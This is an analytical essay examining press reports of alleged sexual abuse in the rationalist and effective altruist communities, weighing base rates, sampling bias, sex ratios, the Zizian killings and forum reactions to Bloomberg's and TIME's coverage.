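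Others thought ordinary conditions could explain everything in the article. A LessWrong commenter who sympathised with the women listed several: a preoccupation with status, more men than women, overlapping social and professional lives, widespread conflicts of interest, and an acceptance of sexual openness and edgy behaviour, which the commenter mostly liked. Together with a handful of rich funders and many informal workplaces, these conditions create plenty of opportunity for abuse, even in a group that doesn't talk about extinction.

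The belief helped to create these conditions, in which the abuse allegedly took place. Many people moved to Berkeley, shared houses there and lived on grants because they were worried about AI, and CFAR's donors paid for its workshops largely for the same reason. But gold rushes and film industries create similar conditions, so this belief was only one of many that could have had that effect.

The community can reduce the harm only by caring less about AI if the belief causes it directly, but if the belief works mostly through shared houses and overlapping careers, people can keep it and change those arrangements. Brennan's advice is mostly practical, and includes keeping work, housing and therapy separate, having several friends who aren't rationalists, and being suspicious of any long chain of reasoning that ends in hurting someone.

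### How far "cult" fits

Several of the people Huet interviewed called the community's dynamics "cult-like", understandably, since a small group believes it can prevent an apocalypse. Yuan said members quietly saw themselves as chosen because they were clever enough to understand the danger and save everyone from it, which made them feel "cosmically significant". After the article appeared, a LessWrong reader who knew the community only online wrote that it did look like a cult from outside, and that putting one idea above everything else will gradually ruin everything else.

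The comparison with a cult is weakest when applied to the leader. According to Brennan, Yudkowsky has stayed away from community-building, surrounds himself with people who disagree with him, and rarely tells his readers to do anything. The community also had great trouble excluding people because it has no membership to revoke. Brennan considers the community remarkably functional overall and uses "dysfunctional" for a handful of small groups.

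Brennan partly blames Yudkowsky's early blog posts for these problems, because they seem to promise an art of thinking that will make readers brilliant, successful and important to the future of humanity. Some readers arrive hoping for an authority who will remake their minds and give them a role in that future. Many of those who ended up in dysfunctional groups were mentally ill, traumatised, unemployed or barely able to afford housing. They found a community of ordinary people with no special techniques to offer, and some kept looking for an authority who had them.

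AI enters Brennan's explanation here, in a way that Huet didn't describe. Someone who expects human extinction may find it hard to care about being a nurse or a novelist, but most people can't become AI safety researchers, so they attach themselves to any project that might help. If they believe that depression or attention deficit disorder is all that stops them from preventing the end of the world, they will do almost anything to fix it, including having ten-hour conversations about their own minds with someone who claims to know how. On this account, the belief does the most harm to people at the edge of the field who don't have jobs in it. This seems to me a more plausible explanation of how expecting catastrophe could lead to exploitation than anything in Bloomberg, although it explains who becomes vulnerable better than who takes advantage of them.

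Brennan's most useful finding is that the dysfunctional groups spent their time differently from healthier ones. Members of Benton House remembered learning to drive, writing, helping somebody immigrate and scrambling about thirty eggs in a wok. People from the dysfunctional groups remembered tense ten-hour discussions about whether eating the last chip meant you were planning to let your comrades down. Even within Leverage, the people starting a cryptocurrency stayed fairly normal, unlike those who spent their days analysing one another.

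The contrast inside Leverage is the closest this literature comes to a controlled comparison, because the people involved shared an employer and a set of ideas. It's still weak evidence, because everyone Brennan interviewed knew how each group had turned out, and a group that is already falling apart will spend more time talking about its feelings. One interviewee doubted there was anything to explain and suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, only "more interestingly dysfunctional", a possibility Brennan leaves open.

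### The Zizians

The Zizians are the most violent group to come out of this scene, and their case might seem to settle the question in Huet's favour. Investigators have linked the group to six deaths. Outsiders named it after Ziz, its alleged leader's pseudonym. Its members are young, highly intelligent computer scientists who appear to share radical beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity and AI, according to Fortune (2026).

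Barmann (2026), in *One of the Zizian Cult Members Has Now Been Charged*, describes a series of violent incidents linked to the Zizians. In November 2022, tenants facing eviction from a property in Vallejo, California, allegedly attacked their landlord with knives and a sword. He lost an eye and shot one of them dead. On New Year's Eve, somebody shot a member's parents in their Pennsylvania home. In January 2025, someone killed the landlord a day after the district attorney had identified him as the only eyewitness to the 2022 attack. The same month, a shootout on a Vermont highway killed a US Border Patrol agent and a member of the group.

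The courts have moved slowly. In February 2026, WHYY's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* reported on defendants in three states. Two are charged over the attack in Vallejo, where the court has postponed their trial several times, and a third is charged with killing the landlord. A 22-year-old woman could face the death penalty over the agent's death. In July 2026, Vermont Business Magazine's *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence* reported that her lawyer had been waiting 18 months for the government's evidence and had received little of it.

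In June 2026 Pennsylvania prosecutors charged the murdered couple's daughter. The district attorney was certain that she had arranged the killings but admitted having no "smoking gun" and could not give a motive, according to VTDigger's *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged* (2026). The daughter had denied it in a letter the year before. The alleged leader is charged with gun, drug, trespassing and obstruction offences, not with the killings. Her lawyers, quoted in the San Mateo Daily Journal, say that she rejects the name "Zizian" and denies that she and her friends formed a cult. She faces up to 15 years in prison on a federal gun charge, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) reported in November that she would conduct her own defence.

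Members of the group expected AI to take control of the Earth, Barmann writes, and thought that humans should set it an example by treating animals well. But Brennan attributes the violence to an obscure version of decision theory, the study of how to choose well, in which you should always escalate when someone threatens you. The idea is that if others can predict that you will never give in, they have no reason to threaten you, so a policy of fighting back can benefit you even though carrying it out would be ruinous. The policy can deter only people who know about it, and a police officer at a traffic stop does not know that the driver holds it.

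As evidence, Brennan cites the man accused of killing the landlord, who seems to have had little contact with Ziz beyond reading her blog. If he is guilty and acted because of the ideas, then belief alone led him to kill, without coercion or isolation, which would be strong evidence that ideas matter. But Brennan also admits that any claim about the Zizians is speculative, because the group has no former members to interview. The known facts also suggest ordinary motives, since the tenants were facing eviction and the landlord was about to testify.

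The Zizian case is a poor test of Huet's thesis. She argued that people who were central to AI safety escaped the consequences of sexual misconduct because others valued their work. The Zizians had no position in the field to protect, and they are accused of different crimes. Their case shows that someone can take ideas from this community and end up in a gunfight, but thousands of other people took in many of the same ideas, including the expectation of doom, without turning to violence.

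### What the study of doomsday groups adds

People who compare the AI safety community to an apocalyptic sect often expect believers to cling harder to a prophecy once it has failed. This idea comes from *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They had infiltrated a small group around a Chicago-area housewife who said that aliens had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954. By their account, when neither the flood nor the promised flying saucers arrived, the believers kept their faith and began trying to win converts. The book helped launch the theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with what they see.

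*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) uses newly unsealed archives to argue that this account is largely false and that the psychologists knew it. The group had been seeking converts well before the predicted date. Afterwards its leader recanted and the group soon dissolved. Later researchers who looked for the same effect generally didn't find it either. A failed prediction left one Baha'i group smaller and less enthusiastic, and Jehovah's Witnesses made less effort to win converts after theirs. Kelly thinks survivorship bias has misled scholars who believe most sects survive such failures, because a sect that still exists is much easier to study than one that fell apart.

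In a LessWrong discussion of the paper *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, one commenter thought Kelly was overselling the gap between *When Prophecy Fails* and what happened, but admitted to not being an expert and not having read the book. Even a milder version of Kelly's findings would undermine the confident claim that evidence doesn't change doomsday believers' minds.

It would tell us much less about abuse, because this research doesn't measure how members treat each other. It is about what people do after a prophecy fails, and most people who expect an AI catastrophe haven't named a day on which everyone could see that they were wrong. One detail is relevant to Yuan's account. A physician in the group lost his job at a university health centre after trying to convert his student patients, yet this sacrifice didn't keep the group together when the saucers failed to come. The researchers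 were also responsible for some of the clearest manipulation that Kelly documents. They fabricated psychic messages, interfered in a child welfare investigation, and let Riecken pose as a spiritual authority, all for work they evidently considered important.

Journalists looking into rationalist groups find the ones that ended in scandal, because nobody writes features about people who expected the end of the world and lived together without incident. This is the reverse of the survivorship bias that affects historians of sects, who find the groups that lasted. Brennan knew of other rationalist groups whose only harm was "bad takes" but left them unnamed for privacy.

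### Comparisons that could separate belief from social structure

Telling whether the belief or the way of life does more harm would require comparing groups that differ in only one of the two. None of the evidence so far makes that comparison, but some real groups come close to allowing it.

| Comparison | What the two groups share | If the belief matters most | If social structure matters most |
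|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety researchers in university departments and in Berkeley group houses | Fear of an AI catastrophe | Similar problems in both | More in the group houses |
| Rationalist group houses and those of other Bay Area startup workers | Housing, money and careers that overlap | More among the rationalists | Similar problems in both |
| Effective altruists working on AI and on global health | Many of the same conferences, and CEA's complaints team | More among those working on AI | Similar problems in both |

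The global health comparison looks the most promising, because CEA's team would handle complaints from both groups and could count them in the same way. But people who work on AI may be more likely to be men, to live in the Bay Area and to share a house with colleagues. A researcher would have to compare people in similar circumstances, and there may be too few complaints for that. Women who think nobody will act on a complaint will also make fewer of them, so a low count could mean either that there was little abuse or that women had given up reporting it.

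An experiment could test part of Huet's argument more directly. Researchers would show members of the community the same account of a complaint, but tell them, at random, that the accused man does important work on AI safety, is an equally talented malaria researcher, or is an accountant. They would then ask each member what the organisers should do. If members are more lenient toward the AI researcher than the malaria researcher, the community excuses people for helping to prevent extinction. If they treat the two researchers alike but are harsher on the accountant, it excuses people for talent, as film studios and universities have done. People are probably stricter in a survey than they would be with a friend, so finding no difference would prove little, but a large difference would be hard to explain away.

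## Can eight interviews show how common abuse was?

Huet's broadest claim is that sexual harassment and abuse are "distressingly common" in this subculture, which she based on interviews with eight women. To work out how common abuse was, you need to know how many women were abused, how many women there were in all, and over how many years. Huet gave only a partial count of the women who were abused, and didn't give the total number of women or the number of years.

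How the women were selected is a bigger difficulty than how few there were. Even eight interviews with these results would have been alarming if Huet had drawn the names at random from a list of every woman in the community. All eight women described casual misogyny. If only half of the women in the community had experienced it, the chance of getting eight out of eight in a random draw would be 1 in 256. Five of the eight also alleged sexual assault or misconduct. If the true figure were one woman in five, a random draw would turn up five or more such women only about once in a hundred tries.

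Huet was looking for women who had something to report and were willing to talk to her. That is a sensible way to report on abuse, but it makes the share of her interviewees with bad experiences depend mostly on how she searched. The women came from "all levels of the community", which suggests that newcomers weren't the only ones affected, but it doesn't make the eight representative. Huet didn't say how many women she approached, or whether any told her that nothing had happened to them.

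The size of the community is also unclear. It has hundreds of members if you count only the people who go to parties at Bay Area group houses, or thousands if you count everyone who has been to a workshop or conference. Five women are 5 per cent of 100, but less than 1 per cent of 600. The period is unclear too, since most of the incidents have no date. If the five cases were spread over eight years in a community of 600 women, the rate would be about one woman in a thousand each year. It would be lower if many women had come and gone.

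If the accounts are true, all of these figures are minimums, because they include only women who spoke to Huet. The real rate could be several times higher, but her article gives no way to tell how much higher.

### The cardiologists

Readers on LessWrong and the EA Forum responded to the article by linking to Scott Alexander's 2015 Slate Star Codex essay *Cardiologists and Chinese Robbers*. It begins with a long list of news stories about cardiologists. Several performed hundreds of unnecessary operations for money, others sexually harassed students or staff, and one hired a hitman to kill a rival. Alexander then admits that he has no reason to think cardiologists are worse than anyone else, and that he chose them because one had yelled at him for calling late at night about a patient.

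The title refers to what Alyssa Vance called the "Chinese robber fallacy", attacking a group for a problem that other groups have just as much. There are more than a billion Chinese people, so if one in a thousand is a robber, a critic can give a million true examples. Those examples would not show that Chinese people rob more than others do. Most people know not to judge a group by one example, but it is less obvious that a million examples can be just as useless.

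Alexander also asks his readers to estimate how brutal American police are from the stories they have heard, assuming there are 100,000 officers. Then he asks what they would think if there were 500,000, in which case the same stories would imply a rate one-fifth as high. He raises the same question about harassment in Silicon Valley, where readers have heard many lurid stories but probably don't know how many people work there or whether similar industries are any better.

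The argument needs some adjustment for Huet's article, because the community she covers is tiny compared with China. If a kind of abuse affects one woman in 10,000, a reporter who looks for it among 600 women will probably find no cases. Five true accounts would therefore rule out a very low rate. But sexual harassment is not rare anywhere. *EA sexual harassment* (Young 2026) cites an American workplace survey in which 35 per cent of women said they had experienced it at some point in their careers. If that were also true of 600 women in this community, 210 of them could describe being harassed, though often by a man outside it, and a reporter would need to find only eight of them.

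One EA Forum reader thought people were drawing too strong a conclusion from the essay. The reader said that a list of cases doesn't prove a group is worse than average, but that the group may still be worse, and that the Catholic Church could have made the same argument in response to the first articles about abusive priests. Another reader replied that a list you would expect to see either way is no evidence, and that Bloomberg would have published the same article if abuse had been half or twice as common. The first reader answered that in that case we should assume the community is about average, which leaves a lot of room for improvement.

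The second reader's argument is mostly right but slightly overstated. In a community with twice as much abuse, a reporter would find sources more quickly and would probably hear about more men and worse behaviour. If eight of ten women Huet contacted had such stories, that would suggest a much higher rate than if eight of two hundred did. Readers don't know how many women she contacted, so her article should change their estimate of the rate only slightly.

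One LessWrong reader found no good evidence of above-average abuse but still thought the community should try to find out. Another objected that an inquiry would itself make the accusation look more credible, and compared the idea to asking the Democratic Party to investigate internet rumours that its staff traffic children. The comparison is poor because Huet's sources described things that had happened to them, several gave their names, and CFAR itself had found the allegations against Dill credible.

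### Women a reporter won't find

Several commenters replied that there were many more cases than the eight interviews showed. One explained on the EA Forum why a reporter would miss most of them. Many women tell nobody, or tell only a therapist or a friend. Magazines can't afford to search for long, so they are more likely to find stories that are already public. A woman the reporter does find may not want to relive what happened or have strangers dissect it on the EA Forum, and she may worry that the man will recognise her. She may also keep quiet because she thinks the story would harm effective altruism's work, a reason women in most workplaces don't have.

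The same commenter compared the accounts to drunk-driving arrests. A driver's first arrest might follow one bad decision, but someone with three arrests has almost certainly driven drunk many times, because the police catch so few drunk drivers. This inference works because all three arrests are of the same person and we know roughly how rarely the police catch drunk drivers. We don't know how many men the accounts in Huet's article concern or what share of cases reach a reporter. Three accounts of the same man would be strong evidence about him but much weaker evidence of how many such men there are. The commenter recognised this problem and didn't offer an estimate.

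A LessWrong commenter distrusted comparisons with the base rate (how common abuse is in a comparable population) for three reasons. Women seldom report sexual assault, women who have experienced it leave the community, and others hear about it and never join. Someone replied that women under-report in every group, including the comparison population, so the effects should cancel out unless under-reporting is worse in this community. They said it might be less common among people who value speaking plainly. They also said that departures could distort the figures, but that women who think AI safety work is important might put up with more from colleagues there than from players at a local card-game club. Women who never joined, they added, don't affect the rate.

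The answer about women who never joined is correct, although the community still loses them. The answer about under-reporting holds only if abused women are as likely to report the abuse in this community as elsewhere. Suppose one in ten reports it elsewhere, but only one in twenty does here because she expects to lose work and friends. If both places had the same number of reports, twice as many women would have been abused here. The women's accounts of retaliation are a reason to suspect that reporting is less likely here, although they come from the same eight interviews.

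Under-reporting also skews comparisons between reports in one place and a survey in another. An anonymous survey includes women who never complained, so its figure will nearly always be much higher than a count of complaints or of women who spoke to a magazine. Comparing Huet's five women with a national survey will make the community look far safer than it is.

A survey of current members can greatly understate how common harassment was if women who experienced it are more likely to leave. Suppose ten women in a community of 100 have been harassed, and five of them leave, along with nine of the other 90 who go for ordinary reasons. A survey of the remaining 86 will find five who have been harassed, or just under 6 per cent instead of 10. Huet's interviews have the opposite bias, since women who had already left were freer to talk.

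### The arithmetic of a male majority

A commenter called pmk, who posted on both forums, showed that women could be at greater risk in this community even if its men were no worse than men elsewhere. If 1 per cent of men harass women, a group of 900 men and 100 women would have nine harassers for every 100 women. A group of 500 men and 500 women would have five harassers, or one for every 100 women. Each woman's risk would therefore be nine times higher in the first group.

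The factor of nine holds only if every harasser targets the same number of women however many are around, and if the incidents are spread evenly among the women. The example also leaves out harassment by women and harassment of men, and assumes that men behave the same way whether or not they are in a large majority. But women in a small minority might warn one another faster, or they might have fewer allies.

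The first assumption matters most. A man with limited free time may harass two women whether he knows 20 or 200. But suppose he harasses one in ten of the women he meets. In the group with 100 women, the nine harassers would each target ten, for a total of 90 incidents, or 0.9 per woman. In the equal group, the five harassers would each target 50, for a total of 250 incidents, or 0.5 per woman. The risk would still be higher where women are scarce, but only 1.8 times as high.

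An EA Forum commenter put the ratio in effective altruism at about two men to each woman, and among rationalists at nine to one at best. These weren't survey results, but they show why it matters which group you mean:

| Men to each woman | Men | Women | Harassers | Risk per woman, if each harasser targets a fixed number of women | Risk per woman, if each targets a fixed share of the women he meets |
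|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 900 | 100 | 9 | 9 times | 1.8 times |
| 2 | 667 | 333 | 6.7 | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The multiples compare each group with one that has equal numbers of men and women. Using pmk's assumptions, the same commenter calculated that rationalist women would face three times the usual rate of misconduct even if rationalist men committed only a third as much as other men. The commenter was also tired of this kind of speculation. Climbing gyms can also have two men for every woman, and the commenter, who went to one, didn't expect there to be hidden, egregious misconduct there.

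pmk also did not claim to know whether men in these communities are like other men. These men might be more likely to harass women because they are socially clumsy or enjoy breaking norms, or less likely because they are shy or hold themselves to high moral standards.

The calculation separates two questions that people on both sides kept confusing. A woman deciding whether to move into a Berkeley group house wants to know her own risk, whether it comes from the men's behavior or from the sex ratio. She can compare it with the risk in her next-best option, perhaps a software company or a university department. But somebody who wants to know whether a belief about AI makes men behave worse should compare them with men in another group where women are just as scarce, because a high rate per woman might only reflect the sex ratio.

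### Counts and surveys since 2023

Effective altruists tried to collect better data. In *Plans for investigating and improving the experience of women*, Catherine describes a project she and a colleague at CEA began in December 2022, after some "very sad posts by women" on the EA Forum. The project included about 40 interviews and an analysis of survey data, but Young looked for published results in May 2026 and found none.

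CEA's community health team also requested a survey on sexual harassment and gender-related experiences. The research organisation Rethink Priorities ran it over the winter of 2023, according to *Announcing Surveys on Community Health, Causes, and Harassment* (Moss, 2023). The following March, *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Jamie E and Sleegers, 2024) reported the results of a companion survey on satisfaction and trust, but the harassment results don't seem to be public.

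Repeated surveys can show whether sexual misconduct at universities is rising or falling. The Harvard Crimson (2024) reported on a survey sent to students at ten American universities in April 2024. Harvard's president said that sexual misconduct had declined significantly since a 2019 survey but "remains alarmingly high". Huet's critics and defenders couldn't say whether misconduct in their own community was rising or falling.

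Young, who doubts that effective altruism is unusually bad, estimated the rate of misconduct from complaints instead. CEA's team had reported handling about 19 cases of interpersonal harm in 2021. Young judged that three to six of these clearly involved sexual misconduct and divided that number by an estimated 4,700 to 10,000 effective altruists, which gives 0.03 to 0.13 per cent a year. Harvard, Stanford and MIT received yearly reports of sexual misconduct equal to roughly 0.6 to 2 per cent of their members, and opened formal investigations equal to 0.09 to 0.17 per cent.

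These figures are hard to compare. Students often live, study and go to parties on the same campus, while many effective altruists meet only occasionally, so universities have more opportunities for misconduct per person. A student may also find it more natural to go to a university office than a rationalist would to go to CEA about something that happened at a friend's house. A low number of complaints can mean that a place is safe, or that people there don't bother to complain. Young gives the example of Durham University in England, which spent several years at or near the top of the British rankings for reported sexual assaults after it made reporting easier.

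The only survey percentages Young gives for effective altruists come from a survey of Slate Star Codex readers. Among the women who answered, 18 per cent of effective altruists and 20 per cent of the others had experienced sexual harassment at work. Outside work, the figures were 57 and 61 per cent. The survey asked about their whole lives, so most of the men responsible may have had nothing to do with effective altruism. The commenter who first cited the numbers doubted that they proved anything either way.

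A good survey would also need consistent rules about who counts as an effective altruist. An EA Forum commenter pointed out that if women report harassment by anyone they think of as an effective altruist, but researchers divide by a stricter count of members, the rate will be too high. The commenter wanted an outside firm to run the survey and let women name the men in confidence, so that the firm could tell whether ten accounts concerned ten men or two. Someone else preferred Rethink Priorities, worrying that outsiders wouldn't understand the community's many settings well enough to ask the right questions. The public would probably trust the outside firm more, and the firm could ask insiders to check its questions.

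### Judging how people handle a complaint

Fran, who organises events for effective altruists, replied to Young that these comparisons often don't matter much in practice. If 10 per cent of people were harassed at most events, and 40 per cent or 0.2 per cent at hers, she would want to know why. If the figure at hers were 8 per cent, she might mention the comparison in the first paragraph of an internal report, then spend the rest on what was going wrong and what to do about it. She also found it odd that a community that urges people to give more and eat less meat than average would ask about the average when it comes to sexual harassment.

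Young answered that the first step in solving a problem is to find out how bad it is. If effective altruism had much more harassment than universities, it could probably improve by copying them, but if not, their methods probably wouldn't help. Universities might still do some things better even if their overall rates were similar, but Young's argument is a good reason to collect the data. It doesn't justify an organiser putting off dealing with a problem she already knows about.

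A LessWrong commenter thought it would be more useful to ask why the response to a particular incident had been inadequate. Answering that requires knowing what the people in charge heard, what they did and what they should have done, but not how common abuse was. The mistakes CFAR's council made in handling complaints about Dill, such as revealing who had complained in confidence, would have been serious even if nobody else in Berkeley had ever faced a complaint.

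Eight interviews also can't show how often the community mishandles complaints. Women told Huet that people ostracised those who complained, but Pang was satisfied with much of what CEA did for her. To find out which experience is more typical, someone would have to look at all the complaints, including those that ended well. At CEA this might be easier than measuring abuse itself, because the team has records of the cases it handles and an outside reviewer could read a whole year's worth. Private mediators, like the one Shen described, may not keep any records.

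## How did the story differ from TIME's, and how was it received?

Charlotte Alter of TIME obtained a written record of one complaint that people had tried to settle among themselves. In late 2021, a woman accused a man who helped run a San Francisco group house of sexual misconduct, and his housemates started a shared document to discuss what to do. One of them wrote that roughly 1 to 10 per cent of people have committed sexual assault, depending on the definition, and that this implied "a probability between 27% and 96%" of living with somebody who had done something horrible.

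The arithmetic works for a house with about 31 other residents. If each has a 1 per cent chance of having committed an assault, the chance that none of them has is 0.99 to the power of 31, or 73 per cent, so the chance that at least one has is 27 per cent. At 10 per cent each, that chance rises to 96 per cent. But this is the risk before anyone has complained, and the housemates had a complaint about a particular man. The woman who ran the house with him also said he had once climbed into her bed without her consent. The housemates could learn almost nothing about him from the number of offenders in an average large house. He denied both women's allegations to Alter and said the first came months after a messy breakup.

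Alter's investigation came out in February 2023, about a month before Huet's, and she described her evidence in more detail. She drew on interviews with more than 30 people. She wrote that the women's accounts were corroborated by other people involved, people the women had confided in soon afterwards, and documents and screenshots from the time. The San Francisco police confirmed that the two women from the house had filed reports. Alter also interviewed the mediator the housemates had brought in, who said that people had misrepresented her words and that she believed all of the women. Huet's article includes no reply from any accused man, so it is harder to assess.

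### Different causes from some of the same women

| | TIME | Bloomberg Businessweek |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | Charlotte Alter | Ellen Huet |
| Main subject | Effective altruism | Rationalists and AI safety |
| Women | Seven, who alleged anything from harassment to sexual assault | Eight, of whom five alleged sexual assault or misconduct |
| Where | Mostly the Bay Area, but also three other states and overseas | The Bay Area scene |
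| Main causes | A large male majority, polyamory, overlapping work and private lives, and men's control of jobs and funding | Belief in a coming AI catastrophe |
| Psychosis and drugs | Not covered | A large part of the article |
| Accused men named | None | Brent Dill |

Joseph, Gopalakrishnan and Shen appear in both articles, so the counts of seven and eight women overlap. The combined total is probably 12 or 13 at most, and it could be lower because some of the anonymous women may also have spoken to both reporters. Gopalakrishnan wrote on the EA Forum that she was one of the people who had told Alter about the mediator. Reporters often find sources through other sources, but these connections mean that the two articles, published a month apart, are not independent samples of the community.

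Alter reported something close to Huet's main idea. Women told TIME that effective altruism's noble aims could work as a moral shield, letting members see themselves as saving humanity however they treated the people around them. Joseph called this a "white knight savior complex". People could think this way without believing in an AI apocalypse, even in a movement that only bought mosquito nets. Huet tied a similar idea to the fear of extinction.

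Alter also gave polyamory much more weight than Huet, who dealt with it in a few sentences. Several of Alter's sources considered it a key reason effective altruism had become hostile to women. One had met an older man at a conference when she was an undergraduate, and he soon suggested she join his polyamorous relationship. Alter acknowledged that many people, including many women, enthusiastically consent to such arrangements. Nobody had current data on how common they were among effective altruists, and her only figure, about 30 per cent, was an estimate by a former EA data scientist.

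In a video posted soon after TIME published its story, Joseph blamed hacker houses for the Bay Area having so many of these problems. These are shared homes where people in technology live and do much of their networking. She likened them to "frat houses backed by billions in capital" with no human resources department. She later added that casual psychedelic use made date rape more likely, because a woman on these drugs often cannot consent. In her summary of the video, she mentions neither polyamory nor fear of AI.

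One woman's experiences have therefore been used as evidence for at least three explanations. This is possible because a woman can know exactly what a man did to her without knowing whether he would have done it in a similar scene where nobody was polyamorous, or where nobody worried about AI. The reporters largely chose the main cause themselves, and each choice matched the subject the reporter had set out to cover.

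### Joseph's two accounts of the dinner

Both reporters told the story of Joseph's dinner with the older man, and they included different details.

| | TIME | Bloomberg |
|---|---|---|
| Place | A Japanese restaurant in New York City | Not given |
| Year | 2018 | Not given |
| Joseph | 22 and still in college | 22 |
| How it came about | Someone introduced them | People encouraged her to go because he was close to Peter Thiel |
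| The man | Prominent in AI, connected to effective altruism, nearly twice her age | A startup founder of about 40 in rationalist circles |
| His reported remarks | "Pedophilic relationships" between "very young women and older men" were a good way to transfer knowledge | It was normal for a 12-year-old girl to have sex with adult men, and a noble way to pass on knowledge; Yudkowsky had based a character on him |
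| Afterwards | Nothing reported | He followed her home, insisted on staying and slept on the living room floor |
| Support | A roommate confirmed that Joseph had talked about it | None mentioned |

The two versions don't contradict each other. The largest difference is the overnight stay, which Alter may have left out for many reasons, including Joseph's wishes. A roommate would be an obvious person to ask about a stranger on the living room floor, if the two shared that home at the time, but Huet doesn't mention asking.

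Huet introduced Joseph in that sentence as the woman who had moved to the Bay Area, so most readers would have assumed the dinner took place there. According to TIME, it took place on the other side of the country, before Joseph had finished college. That makes the dinner weaker evidence about life in Berkeley's group houses, though it still reveals a good deal about the man.

Each reporter also linked him to the community she was writing about. CEA's community health team wasn't certain who he was, but thought it recognised a man who used to be involved with the rationalists and had long criticised effective altruism. Huet's label therefore seems to fit him better. The team said it had banned this man from CEA's events almost five years earlier, which dates the ban to 2018, the same year as the dinner, though it is unclear which came first. The team seems to have learned of Joseph's account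 only recently, so it must have had other grounds for the ban.

Bloomberg's extra details mattered to some readers. One EA Forum commenter, who had been very critical of Alter's article, had taken "very young women" to mean adults and so thought "pedophilic" was the wrong word. After reading that the man had been talking about a 12-year-old, and had then insisted on staying the night, the commenter called Huet's article "so much more damning". On LessWrong, someone who dismissed most of the allegations as old and already dealt with made an exception for the overnight stay, and wanted somebody to look into it. Alter's version was better corroborated, but it was vague about the age and the overnight stay, the details that most troubled these readers.

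### LessWrong votes the article down

The user who shared Huet's article on LessWrong, under the title *Abuse in LessWrong and rationalist communities in Bloomberg*, called the allegations damning but expected the forum to respond with "minimization and denial". Readers downvoted the link to a score of about zero, and many of the comments attacked the article.

One user, who thought LessWrong had already dealt with these cases, defended the downvotes. The user argued that the right time to ask what had gone wrong was when members first learned of the cases, and that the worst time was just after a journalist had published a misleading article to hurt members. Reacting to the article, the user said, would give any hostile writer "a button they can press to make your forum talk for weeks" about nothing.

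This policy makes sense for people who were there in 2018, but forums gain new members every year. A woman who joined LessWrong in 2022 had missed the discussion of Dill, and a score of zero made her less likely to see this one. The argument also works only if everything in the article was already known, and Pang's and Shen's accounts and the overnight stay were new to many readers.

A LessWrong moderator took the charge of minimisation personally. The moderator had read a draft of Taylor's first post and encouraged her to publish it, had taken the allegations against Dill seriously, and had later banned him from the site, and asked whether that was minimisation or denial. The moderator added that the ban was for patterns of argument and misbehaviour related to the alleged abuse, not directly for the abuse itself. The moderator thought a website could accept writing from people who shouldn't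 be free to walk the streets, just as the original Oxford English Dictionary accepted contributions from a murderer in an asylum. In the moderator's view, people who run events in person had a duty to keep them safe, but people who run a website knew too little to judge such cases fairly.

The distinction is reasonable when someone only writes on a site, but it is harder to maintain when the site also advertises gatherings. The online meetup where the banned founder spoke had been announced on LessWrong, and none of the site's readers objected.

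Women in the thread disagreed with each other. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), said she had never encountered sexual misconduct in the community. She allowed that this might be because she was not young and attractive, but thought it more likely that the article was "extremely biased". Someone replied that her experience implied nothing, because abusers pick vulnerable and isolated people and are often charming to everyone else.

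"Nothing" is too strong, because if good experiences never counted as evidence, surveying women could never show that a community was safe. Kosoy's comment is evidence that an established researcher can work in this field without trouble, but the women in Huet's article were mostly newcomers when they met the men they describe.

The woman who wrote that such reactions drive women out of AI was an AI researcher posting under a pseudonym. She visited LessWrong to read about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, and said she had experienced abuse in these communities herself. The first person to reply told her that it is "appropriate to minimize things which are in fact minimal" and advised her to look at the base rates, without mentioning the abuse she had reported.

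Habryka, who runs LessWrong, raised a different objection, arguing that hostile articles discourage members from writing honest histories of what went wrong in their community. He may have had reason to worry, since much of Huet's best-documented material came from insiders who had been candid in public, such as Taylor, Gopalakrishnan and CFAR. Members who saw a national magazine use those accounts to build a case against the community might well keep future ones private.

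But silence harms the community too. Readers could show that Huet had left out Taylor's sleepless nights, but only because Taylor had written about them. If members stopped publishing such accounts, reporters would have to rely more on anonymous interviews, which outsiders cannot check. Habryka's argument therefore also gives organisations a reason to publish their own histories in full before a reporter calls.

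### Effective altruists and the question of whose problem it was

Readers of the EA Forum were kinder to the women. One thanked them for speaking up and called both the stories and the response on LessWrong horrifying, but later added that some saner comments had appeared there. Another was baffled that people seemed more interested in attacking the media than in protecting their community. A third suggested that everyone spend time on their feelings and points of agreement, then wait three days before arguing over the facts.

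The forums differed only in degree. Two things were prominent on the EA Forum as well: the complaint that Huet had presented old, resolved cases as current, and the essay about cardiologists. One commenter there had upvoted corrections to the article but wanted any victims who were reading to know that nobody meant to dismiss them. Many readers downvoted the comment, and the commenter couldn't understand why.

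Alter's article had been more painful for effective altruists because it was about them. A volunteer who organised EA activities in Denmark wrote that the article had made them ashamed of the movement for the first time. They were about to teach a workshop at an academy for talented high school students and didn't know whether to warn the academy. Someone advised them to explain that most movements have had this problem and that there was little reason to think effective altruism was much worse. The volunteer answered that anyone who reminded them at such a moment that abuse happens everywhere would lose them immediately. They later conceded that they had overreacted and that the academy's staff could weigh the evidence for themselves.

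When Bloomberg published, effective altruists could say that the article was about a different community. Mazzola, the EA organiser, asked the moderators to pin a notice saying that the matter had more to do with rationalists and that effective altruists should not have to "pay penance" for it, but she soon withdrew the request. Her irritation dated back to 2018, when she was so angry about the Dill case that she met CFAR's leader to discuss it and then avoided the rationalist community for years. Five years later, people were citing the same case as proof of a problem in effective altruism, which she had deliberately kept apart from that community. Another reader, a self-identified rationalist, agreed that effective altruists did not need to defend the rationalists, who could look after themselves.

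Habryka held almost the opposite view. In an exchange about an EA organisation accused of mistreating its staff, he wrote that he was pretty happy with the integrity of the core rationalist community, but that the broader EA community had "pretty big problems". He considered both well above average, but thought people had trusted them far too much and that many had been hurt as a result.

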